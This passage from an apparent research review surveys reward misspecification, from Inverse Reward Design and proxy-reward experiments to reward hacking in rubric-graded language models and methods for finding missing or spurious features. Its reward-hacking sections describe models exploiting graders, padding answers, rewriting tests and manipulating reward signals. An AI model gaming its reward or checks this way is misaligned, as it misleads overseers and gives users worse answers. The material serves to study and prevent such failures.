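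P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*)·exp(β·w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. The sum is too large to calculate, so the researchers either sample some proxies or treat φ̃ as if it came from β demonstrations by her.

The training world contains no lava, so the lava total in φ̃ is zero for every proxy. The weight on lava therefore affects neither the exponential nor Z, and the robot's credences about that weight do not change when it reads the proxy.

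Uncertainty about the weights doesn't make a robot careful if it maximizes expected reward, because averaging a linear reward over its credences gives the same result as using the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the path whose worst score across the sample is highest.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step. The direct path takes four steps and crosses one lava tile, and the detour takes six steps. The robot assigns equal probability to lava weights of −5, 0 and +5.

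| | Through the lava | Around it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4 | −6 | Through |
| Worst score | −9 | −6 | Around |
| Worst score, no lava feature | −4 | −6 | Through |
| Worst score, one subtracted from the lava count | −4 | −11 | Through |

If no feature registers lava, a lava tile looks like any other tile, and every list of weights favours the direct path by two points, so uncertainty about the weights gives the robot no reason to be cautious. More generally, the robot's uncertainty about which of two paths is better is uncertainty about w·(φ(path 1) − φ(path 2)). Lava adds to this uncertainty only if it changes a recorded feature whose weight is uncertain.

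The last row of the table shows that the choice of a feature's zero also matters. If the designer subtracts one from the lava count, the direct path has a count of 0 and the detour has −1. The uncertainty about lava now affects the detour's score instead of the direct path's, so the cautious robot drives into the lava. Moving a feature's zero never changes a choice based on averages, but it can reverse a choice based on worst cases. To address this, the researchers score every path relative to a reference point. Of the three reference points they tried, the average features in the training world worked best, though they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

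Inverse Reward Design tested its method in gridworlds whose test maps were 5% lava. With an indicator for each terrain, the robot avoided lava reliably, and much more often than a robot that took the proxy reward literally. In another version, one sensor read lava as the target and another read it as grass. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so the robot couldn't tell which sensor's reading the designer meant to reward, and it headed for a tile that both identified as the target.

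The harder versions replaced the indicators with 50 noisy numbers per tile, whose distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer fitted the proxy directly to these numbers, the method worked about as well as before. When she first used a classifier to label each tile as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did much worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so it could mistake a lava tile for a target. Inverse reward design also had to explain the resulting behaviour with a linear reward on the 50 numbers, although the classifier's labels don't depend on them linearly.

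Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a description can contain too little information for the method to work. If the robot recorded terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward on those three numbers would be close to the true one. Caution would also make the robot miss good outcomes, since it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava.

Engineers who train language models can approximate this kind of uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of separately trained reward models whose scores they combine. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduce reward hacking, in which a language model gets high rewards by exploiting errors in the reward model. Ensembles generalized better when their members differed from pretraining onward than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But some hacks survived in both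 cases because all the members made similar errors.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) specifies which errors limit the benefit of averaging reward models. An error that raises the score of every response to a prompt equally is harmless, because it doesn't affect which response scores highest. An error that the models share but that differs between responses remains exploitable after averaging. If ten reward models each have an independent error with variance 1, and also share an error with variance 1, averaging lowers the total variance from 2 to 1.1. Adding more models can't bring it below 1. A feature that none of the models has learned to measure produces a shared error of this kind, just as a missing lava feature does for every list of weights.

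### Nine wrong rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the most systematic early experiments on wrong rewards, reported in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes. For each simulation they wrote a true reward and one or more proxies, with nine proxies in all. They then trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, the largest with between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

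A proxy is misweighted if it includes the right considerations but gets their relative importance wrong. It has the wrong ontology if it uses different considerations from the true objective to capture the same concept. It has the wrong scope if it measures something over too small an area or period.

| Simulation | Mistake | Proxy | True reward fell | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weighting | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
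| Traffic | Weighting | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Ontology | Uses average velocity instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weighting | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ontology | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weighting | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
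| Riverraid | Ontology | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Ontology | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, larger networks got more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of these, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size, so the change was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

The clearest case of wrong ontology is the highway merge. Cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway, and the agent controls the acceleration of some self-driving cars. It observes the position and velocity of each one and of the cars directly ahead and behind. The true reward is higher when commutes are shorter, and the proxy replaces commute time with average velocity. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the ramp. Cars on the highway far outnumbered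 those on the ramp and no longer had to slow down, so average velocity rose. Average commute time also rose, because the stopped cars never reached their destinations.

An invented example shows how both averages can rise. Suppose there are 18 cars on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and 2 on the ramp. If the ramp cars merge, everyone drives at 20 metres per second and takes 50 seconds. If they stop, the other 18 drive at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds, while the 2 wait for the full 300 seconds of the simulation. Average velocity rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second, and average commute time rises from 50 to 66 seconds. The two measures can rank outcomes differently only when an agent finds a way to make the cars' speeds unequal.

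A bad substitute can correlate well with the real thing, so a designer can't rely on correlation to catch it. Pan and colleagues found that hacking usually occurred even though the proxy and the true reward had a strong positive correlation. The highway merge was the only case they tested with a negative correlation.

In the table, proxies with the wrong ontology lowered true reward in three of four cases, and misweighted proxies did so in one of four. Pan and colleagues don't compare the classes or match the mistakes for severity, and the difference is weak evidence. If the class made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still arise about 24% of the time. A wrong ontology can also be harmless. The Riverraid agent that lost points for shooting survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised its true score. A misweighted proxy that counts as harmless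 in the table did harm in another test. When the researchers lengthened training instead of enlarging the network, too little weight on smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward.

The classification is also debatable. A proxy that ignores political cost gives it a weight of zero, so it could be called misweighted. Two of the three ontology cases and two of the five weighting cases would then be harmful. Calling the mistake one of description makes sense if the agent's reward had no access to political cost. But the agent would have behaved in exactly the same way if the designer had recorded political cost and set its weight to zero.

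### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An agent can fail just as badly when the description is complete. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study rewards that credit a useful step toward a goal as well as the goal itself. Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a stepping stone with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward M. The agent needs many attempts to get from the ordinary state to the stepping stone. From there it can stay where it is or go straight to the goal, which returns it to the ordinary state.

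Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the ordinary state has a 1% chance of success. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the proxy gives the stepping stone a reward of 1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, always moving on earns about 0.21 per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 1. An agent that optimizes the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

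The standard way of learning from comparisons can produce this mistake even if the designer doesn't make it by hand. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they also consider what is likely to happen next, so a clip that ends on the stepping stone looks good to them. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the expected future value of the clip's last state to its reward. A learner that fits the usual Bradley-Terry model attributes the whole preference to the clip itself. If the clips are single steps from the same starting state, the learned reward equals the value of each state plus a constant. In their example, an agent trained on such a reward gets stuck whenever M exceeds a threshold, about 1.01 with these probabilities.

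Marklund and colleagues discuss a 2018 experiment in which this also happened. An agent learning to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped on the top rung and stayed there. The danger is greatest when an agent can rarely return to a high-reward state but can easily linger in one that only leads to it. Marklund and colleagues have proved the result only for the three-state example, but they expect it to hold more widely.

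This is a failure of weighting by the test for separating the two mistakes, because the description distinguishes all three states and the weights 0, −1 and 20 would be correct. Potential shaping would also have avoided the problem, since it rewards only changes in progress, not standing still.

### How much a safe reward has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, examines how much a designer would have to communicate for a fixed reward over outcomes to be safe for a very capable agent to maximize. It attributes the danger to the agent's competence. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward would rearrange the world into something people could hardly recognize.

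In the paper's simplest case, every outcome is either safe or unsafe. A fraction q of outcomes is safe, each outcome is achievable with probability p, and the designer wants the agent's choice to be safe with probability v. The proxy then has to contain at least

(1/p)·[v·log₂(v/q) + (1 − v)·log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The expression in brackets is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/p is there because most safe outcomes turn out not to be achievable, so the designer has to identify many of them.

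This bound depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, one in a million is achievable, and v is 0.9, the bound is 8.5 million bits, or only about one megabyte. Marklund and colleagues have far smaller probabilities in mind. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of them.

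A stronger objection is that the theorem assumes outcomes' rewards are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This rules out the coffee robot's reward, in which four weights determine the score of every possible path. The paper also covers a case in which outcomes fall into groups with a common reward, but the groups are still independent. A good set of features is useful because it lets us use the values of familiar outcomes to work out the values of new ones. The theorem shows how hard it is to specify a safe reward without such features, but the difficulty could be different when they are available.

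Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, even when the designer conveys very little information, there is some proxy for which weak enough optimization gives a better result than leaving the agent untrained. In the square-root example, a robot that starts with 2 units of a and stops near 5 has likewise improved matters, though it would do harm if it kept optimizing the same proxy.

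### Language models graded on checklists

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes reward hacking in language models to compression. People's aims depend on many features, and an evaluator reduces these features to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. The hacks the paper surveys range from padding answers to rewriting the tests that check a program. But compression alone doesn't identify the mistake, because even a correct reward gives many different behaviours the same score, and two behaviours can wrongly tie through either a missing feature or bad weights.

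Rubrics, which are checklists of written criteria, make it easier to look for the cause because they state each feature explicitly. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that a second language model, the grader, marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions and separated the grader's errors from gaps in the rubric.

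Grading errors were detected by comparing the grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. With a weak grader on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In these errors, the list of features includes the right one, but the grader measures it incorrectly.

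A strong grader didn't solve the whole problem. On medical questions, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics left too much out. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The researchers call this evidence correlational because they didn't test the effect of changing the rubrics.

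*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) disputes their explanation for medical questions. Its experiments keep the criteria the same but change how the reward combines them. In the table, coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
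|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a shorter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgment | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with added failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Rewritten version with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

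When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can add easy extras to make up for missing the one decision that matters. Before training, the researchers edited answers and recorded how the reward changed. Merely naming a relevant item raised it by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model trained on this reward answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

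Grouping the same criteria, with each group counting only if all its criteria hold, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while new weights recovered none. As with the linear reward on a and b, the facts are on the list, but a weighted sum can't express how they matter together. In terms of feature maps, the verdict on a group is a new feature, the product of the old ones. Whether the original mistake was in the description or in the combination therefore depends on whether that product counts as part of the list or part of the formula.

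Most of the loss remained under every version. The paper attributes the remainder to the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. But appropriateness was no better in the single-group version, which has no such sum. This suggests that the description is missing features, perhaps a measure of how much unrequested material surrounds the important advice. The evidence is weak, because a single all-or-nothing verdict also gives the model little to learn from. In about two-thirds of the batches, all the answers being compared received the same reward.

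On scientific questions, no single change to the original criteria recovered more than 3.2 points, whether it was grouping them, judging them as a whole or rewriting them one by one. Grouping them and rewriting them together, with failure conditions added, recovered 7.5 points, so neither new wording nor new grouping was enough alone. The failure conditions add content missing from the original criteria, such as a penalty for delaying urgent care, but removing them lowered medical appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. Neither team tried adding the missing criteria to an ordinary weighted sum without changing anything else, so we can't tell from the medical results how much of the loss comes from what the rubrics omit and how much from the way the reward adds up the criteria.

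## Finding and repairing a bad feature set

The rubric experiments couldn't show how much of the harm came from missing criteria and how much came from adding the criteria up. A designer repairing a reward has to know what is wrong with it, because the remedy for one fault can make another worse. A missing feature is something people care about that the description leaves out. A distractor is a feature in the description that people don't care about but that may correlate with something they do. An underspecified feature is in the description and may matter, but the human data don't determine its weight. Adding features to the description reduces omissions but gives the learner more distractors, and it doesn't help with underspecified features, which need better data.

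### Corrections that fit no known feature

A robot can sometimes detect a missing feature from the way a person pushes it. Suppose it records a cup's height above the table but not the cup's distance from people. A woman pushes the arm sideways, away from her body, and the cup also drops a little. She could have lowered the cup with much less effort by pushing straight down, which suggests that she cares about something the robot doesn't record. A robot that learns from every push would instead conclude that she wants the cup lower.

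Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, turned this reasoning into a test. After a push u, the robot calculates how the feature totals of its path have changed. It then searches for u*, the weakest push that would have changed them in the same way. Its estimate of how rational the person appears is

β̂ = k / (2·(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where k is the number of dimensions of a push and ‖u‖² is its squared strength. In the underlying model, the probability of a push falls exponentially with the effort it wastes, at a rate β, and β̂ is the rate that best fits the observed push.

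In a two-dimensional example, a push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared strength of 25. Pushing only 3 units down would have lowered the cup just as much, with a squared strength of 9. The difference is 16, so β̂ is 2/(2·16), or about 0.06. If she had pushed 3 units down and only half a unit sideways, β̂ would be 4.

These numbers mean little without a reference. The researchers therefore collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and recorded which values of β̂ were typical when the robot had the relevant feature and when it didn't. From these records, the robot calculates the probability p that a new push concerns a feature it knows. It then changes its weights by

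w_new = w_old + α·p·(φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path)),

where α sets the speed of learning. If p is 1, this is the usual update, and if p is 0, the weights stay the same. (The full formula also adjusts p for how well the new weights would explain the changed totals.)

The researchers first tested the estimate, β̂, on recorded pushes. Twelve people pushed a seven-joint robot arm carrying a cup to correct its height, its distance from a person or the angle of the cup. The researchers could make the same push relevant or irrelevant by removing features from the robot's list. β̂ was significantly higher for relevant pushes. Irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so a robot that treated them as evidence about those features would have learned something false.

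In another study, 12 people corrected the robot arm while it was learning. When the arm lacked the relevant feature, the cautious update brought its paths significantly closer to the intended ones than the usual update did. The two updates did not differ significantly when the arm had the feature.

The test misses an omitted feature when the person's correction also makes sense under the listed features. If someone pushes the cup straight down to keep it clear of a lamp, and the robot records height but not lamps, her push is the most efficient way to lower the cup. The robot then learns that she wants it low everywhere. The test can also raise a false alarm, because a clumsy push gives a low β̂ even when the list is complete.

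### Teaching the missing feature

Slower learning protects the robot from a false conclusion, but it still doesn't know what the person wanted. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, let her teach it:

1. After a correction, the robot estimates β̂. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot updates its weights as usual. Otherwise it asks for help.
2. The person gives several feature traces. In each one, she guides the arm from a state where the missing feature is strong to a state where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts above the laptop and moves away until she is comfortable with the distance.
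3. A neural network learns to turn the raw state into a number between 0 and 1 that falls along every trace.
4. The robot adds this number to its features with a weight of zero. It then goes back to the push it couldn't explain, uses that push to fit the new feature's weight, and plans a new path.

The network learns from a Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards. Every state in a trace should rank above all later ones. The starting states of different traces should tie with each other, and so should the final states. The person never has to assign a number, and ten traces of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, yield 7,500 comparisons.

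The researchers first provided the traces themselves, for six features on a seven-joint arm. They tested each learned feature on 10,000 states across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Ten traces were enough for the network to reproduce most of the features well. It did worst on a feature that penalized passing between two objects. It also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, because the two happened to be correlated. The researchers therefore gave it only one or the other, which meant that someone still had to decide which raw inputs were relevant.

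They then compared complete rewards learned using feature traces with a neural-network reward fitted to full demonstrations, on three tasks with one missing feature each. Feature traces gave a reward closer to the true one at every amount of data, although the demonstrations were longer, at 61 states on average. The neural-network reward did not consistently improve with more demonstrations.

The pandemic forced the user study into simulation, so 12 people used a cursor to drag a simulated arm and gave ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer in quality to the experts' than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on these features beat the demonstration method, even though that method used experts' demonstrations on the real arm. But experts supplied the corrections that set the weights, all the participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers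 told them which feature to teach. Someone who dislikes what a robot is doing may not know which feature is bothering her. There is also no obvious place to start a trace for a feature such as comfort.

Bobu and colleagues' 2022 extension starts with an empty feature list. The person teaches every feature with traces, then gives demonstrations to show how the features combine. This method usually outperformed the network trained only on demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

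Mehta and Losey do not give the robot a list of features. Their robot generates slightly altered versions of what the person did and trains three networks to score the original higher. In a simulation with two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, this method performed about as well as one that had all the relevant features from the start. However, they measured only the final path, and a reward that produces one good path can still be wrong elsewhere.

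Traces can also be ambiguous. If a cup stands next to the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) instead keeps the robot's motion fixed and lets the person rearrange the scene. If she moves the laptop away and leaves the cup, only the laptop can explain the edit.

With ordinary traces, every model Ngui and colleagues tested learned to avoid the area around both objects. With edited scenes, a model that recorded the arm's position relative to each object learned to avoid only the laptop. Two models that had to infer the spatial relations marked too wide an area, and the 2021 method never connected the feature to the laptop. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study.

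### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

When the features include a distractor, a learned reward can predict people's choices well and show no problem until an agent optimizes it. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in simulation in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In their Reacher task, a two-joint arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food to a person's mouth with a spoon, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

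The preferences in these experiments were computed from a known true reward, so they contained no human error. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, which has 52,326 comparisons. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on 1,770 comparisons between trajectories the learner had never seen.

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward |
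|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

With only 780 comparisons, the success rates were 4%, 5.7% and 0%, so the extra data made a large difference only in Feeding. Weak optimization can't explain the failures, because the failing behaviour scored higher on the learned rewards than the behaviour of agents trained on the true reward.

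Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and on the force the joints use. The learner also received the joints' angles and speeds and the target's coordinates. Speed happened to be slightly correlated with reward in the training data, so the learned reward gave it a small positive weight, and the optimized arm folded up and spun. The arm performed better as Tien and colleagues removed more of these extra inputs.

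An invented example shows how such a weight can go unnoticed. Suppose the learned reward is −distance + 0.02·speed, and speeds in the training data range from 0 to 5. The speed term then adds at most 0.1, so it can reverse a comparison only if the two distances differ by less than 0.1. But an arm spinning at a speed of 100 gains 2 points, more than it loses by staying one unit away from the target.

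Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error involved a relevant feature. Most training paths approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward favoured a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a short distance. The robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. As with the linear reward on *a* and *b*, the feature list contained the necessary facts, but the learned function had the wrong form.

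In two other experiments, adding a feature helped. The learner for Itch Scratching already had all the raw measurements it needed to recognize a scratch, but the robot performed much better once the researchers added a feature indicating whether it had scratched. A description can therefore pass the sufficiency test and still be hard to learn from. On Feeding, the success rate was 97.3% when the reward learner received data about the food and 4% when it didn't. A missing feature can give distractors more influence. Without the food data, the learner put more weight on a joint angle and some motor commands that were irrelevant to the true reward.

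Two remedies failed. A penalty for straying from the training data made behaviour worse, because the agent found ways to exploit the penalty too. The researchers also ran 50 rounds of sampling new behaviour from the current agent, adding comparisons of it to the data and continuing training. The agent still behaved poorly, even though the reward it was trained on predicted preferences well.

### Why more features can mislead

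Some distractors arise by chance. The 780 comparisons came from only 40 trajectories. With so few, an irrelevant feature has about a 5% chance of having a correlation with the true reward stronger than 0.31 in either direction. With 20 independent irrelevant features, the chance that at least one does is 64%. More trajectories weaken these chance correlations, but they don't remove a correlation that comes from how the data were produced, such as a habit of always approaching the mouth from the front.

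In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a reward based on colour fits the comparisons perfectly. When the colours are swapped, that reward gives the small box the higher score.

Their remedy is to ask for a reason along with each choice. A language model turns a phrase such as "it picks up the large box" into a list of numbers ψ, and a trainable network turns each trajectory into a list φ of the same length. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

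φ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²)·ψ + remainder

Training makes the first part explain the choice. One version of the method also pushes the remainders of the two trajectories toward equal scores. In simulations where the correlation changed after training, the learned rewards were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those of other methods. Even with a reason, the network could in principle compute the "large box" direction from colour if size and colour coincided in every comparison. The reason is most useful when the same phrase also applies to comparisons where colour varies independently of size.

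Language models have distractors too, such as the length and style of a response. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) notes that these features can affect a learned reward without affecting the response's true quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds artificial comparisons to the natural ones in the training data to separate relevant attributes from spurious attributes.

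### Features that the demonstrations leave open

A robot may have the right features but little evidence about some of their weights. Merker and colleagues (May 2026) look for these features by measuring how much each one varies between demonstrations, since features the person neglected vary more.

What counts as a large variance depends on the feature. The method therefore simulates demonstrators who attend to different sets of features and records the variances that result. With σᵢ² for the variance of feature i across the person's demonstrations, the probability that U is the set of neglected features is

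P(U | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(U)·Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | i neglected or not, according to U).

The robot picks the most probable set, tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle those features, and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account. When it fits the weights, it assumes that the first demonstrations contain little information about the neglected features and that the new ones contain little about the others.

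A feature that doesn't matter to the task also varies a lot, and asking about it wastes the person's time, so the robot first has a language model judge whether each feature is relevant. The researchers instructed the model to consider what a typical person would expect, and to label a feature irrelevant if in doubt. This brings back the risk of omission, since someone who minds coffee being carried over the fruit bowl would never be asked about it. The simulations couldn't reveal this problem because the simulated people did not care about the extra objects.

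In those simulations, a robot arm carried a cup past a laptop and a person. The robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four relevant features, and then received up to five more. Asking about the features it had identified worked better than asking about random ones whichever single feature was neglected, and the size of the advantage varied when two were neglected. With four irrelevant objects added, the method did at least as well as random questions in every case.

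The user study's results were less clear. Twelve people gave extra demonstrations on a real arm under three conditions: the robot gave no guidance, showed the path it would take, or named the neglected feature. Learned behaviour improved by 2.1% of the possible range of reward when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 1.8% when it gave no guidance and by 1.6% when it showed the path.

Most of that benefit came from the way the learner weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, naming the feature also made behaviour 1.7% worse. When all three conditions used the same weighting, they didn't differ significantly. Naming the feature did change what people attended to, and it justified the assumption behind the weighting. The researchers supplied the correct feature each time, so the study didn't test whether the robot could find it from real people's demonstrations.

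A variance test also needs a setting in which the feature can vary. If the laptop always sits in a far corner, its distance hardly changes, whether or not people attend to it.

### Asking for comparisons instead

Merker and colleagues published a method in October 2026 that replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons of two paths. The robot starts from the prior described earlier, which is flat for neglected features and pulls the weights of probably irrelevant ones toward zero. This pull is less drastic than deleting a feature, because later answers can outweigh it. Since most of the robot's uncertainty is about the neglected features, it tends to ask about paths that differ in them.

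The researchers simulated 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. On average, the method beat the standard approach by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain came after four questions in a scene with a stove, where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. A version that only pulled irrelevant weights toward zero did better than the standard approach but worse than the full method. When the robot wrongly classified a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good evidence and started with a worse reward.

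In the accompanying user study, 12 people compared simulated paths on a screen. Both the new starting point and an explanation naming the neglected feature significantly improved the reward after ten questions, and each increased the effect of the other. Participants found questions with explanations easier to answer. They also reported much less physical effort than the people who had given demonstrations in the May study, but their overall workload wasn't significantly lower. Again, the researchers told the robot which features were neglected.

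Explanations can narrow people's attention too much. In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected one feature, explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the robot asked more questions. Answers about the laptop alone can't show how to weigh distance from it against spilling coffee. One participant in the user study likewise said it was unclear how much priority the named feature should get over the others.

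### How long to make the list

A longer feature list adds estimation error to the learned reward. Suppose people rate outcomes with random noise of variance 1, and a learner fits a linear reward to n ratings using uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. Leaving out a feature with weight w adds w² to the average squared error, while estimating one more weight adds about 1/n. With 1,000 ratings, 100 irrelevant features add about 0.1, roughly as much as leaving out one feature with a weight of 0.32.

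The number of weights grows faster if features can interact. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* analyses rewards that depend on yes-or-no attributes and on products of pairs of them. Five attributes need 15 weights, and 15 attributes need 120. Each added feature also doubles the number of feature sets the variance method has to evaluate.

By this calculation, long feature lists add little error when data are plentiful. But it covers only the average error on outcomes like those in the data, and optimization favors unusual outcomes, where the error may be much larger. It can drive a missing feature to its minimum, as in the theorem about unmentioned attributes, or push a distractor with a small weight far outside its usual range, as with the spinning arm.

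New answers can correct for a distractor by moving its weight toward zero, but they can't correct for a missing feature, because it has no weight to adjust. This favours a longer list if the designer can ask targeted questions and starts the weights of doubtful features near zero. If the dataset is fixed, a shorter list may be safer. A designer who rejects a distractor should usually fix its weight at zero instead of deleting it, because methods like LESS may need the feature to recognize similar options.

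### Checking a feature set

Before relying on a learned reward, a designer can run three checks, which reveal different faults.

| Check | Missing feature | Distractor | Underspecified feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | Yes, if it affects many choices | Only if the new data break the correlation | Only if the new data vary the feature |
| Behaviour after optimization | Shows harm but not its cause | Yes, if a feature leaves its usual range | Shows harm but not its cause |
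| Pairs that differ in one suspected feature | Yes, if someone suspects it | Yes | Yes |

**Held-out comparisons.** The designer sets aside some of a person's choices and measures how often the reward predicts them. The designer should also ask her some questions twice to find out how accurate a reward could be. If she agrees with herself 95% of the time and the reward predicts only 80% of her choices, something is missing or the reward has the wrong form. A high score proves little. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the preferences in Reacher, some rewards with 99.5% accuracy trained worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. The check is more informative if the held-out data come from a different setting, such as one with the colours of the boxes swapped.

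**Behaviour after optimization.** The designer trains an agent on the reward and asks people to compare its behaviour with behaviour they already consider good. If they prefer the known behaviour but the agent's scores higher on the reward, the reward is wrong. If the known behaviour also scores higher, the agent may have been trained badly. To look for the cause, the designer can list each feature's weight and its range before and after optimization. Tien and colleagues traced Reacher's spinning to joint speed this way. If no recorded feature explains what people dislike, one is probably missing. The agent should run in simulation or under close supervision, because the test is meant to provoke failures.

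**Pairs that differ in one suspected feature.** To test a recorded feature, the designer builds two outcomes that differ only in that feature. If the person is indifferent but the reward is much higher for one, the feature is a distractor. If she has a clear preference but the robot is unsure how much weight to give the feature, the feature is underspecified, and her answer helps to determine the weight. To test a feature that isn't on the list, the designer builds two outcomes that differ in that feature but have identical descriptions. A consistent preference between them means the description fails the sufficiency test. Someone who is indifferent and picks at random has about a 3% chance of favouring the same side in six out of six such pairs.

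Such pairs can be hard to build, because moving a robot's arm changes many features at once. One solution, used by Ngui and colleagues, is to hold the motion fixed and move one object. For a language model, the designer could rewrite an answer to change only its length.

The pairs also need varied backgrounds, because a feature may matter only in combination with another. One preference Ngui and colleagues tested was that the robot should keep away from the laptop only while carrying an open cup. A designer who tested laptop distance only with closed cups would wrongly conclude that it was a distractor.

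The checks should work best in a cycle, though nobody has yet tested the whole cycle. The designer uses optimization to find suspect features that nobody had thought of, tests them with pairs, and then teaches the missing feature, fixes the distractor's weight at zero or asks more questions. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from robot arms and simulations with a handful of relevant features, and the user studies had 12 to 15 participants. The researchers in these experiments knew the true reward, so they could measure how far the learned one was from it. The designer of a household robot or a chatbot has only people's reactions. If the checks find nothing, the designer can't tell whether the feature list is complete or nobody has yet suspected the right feature.

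## Carrying values over when the AI's model of the world changes

People can teach a robot a new feature without changing its other features, but a learning agent can also replace the whole model that its features describe. A value function defined on the old model has no scores for outcomes in the new one, so the agent can't plan until something supplies them. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its classical physics defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined.

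A designer could avoid the problem by defining value over sensor readings alone, because the set of possible readings stays the same when the AI's model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about changes in the world, and an agent may try to manipulate a reward signal that is only a proxy for those changes.

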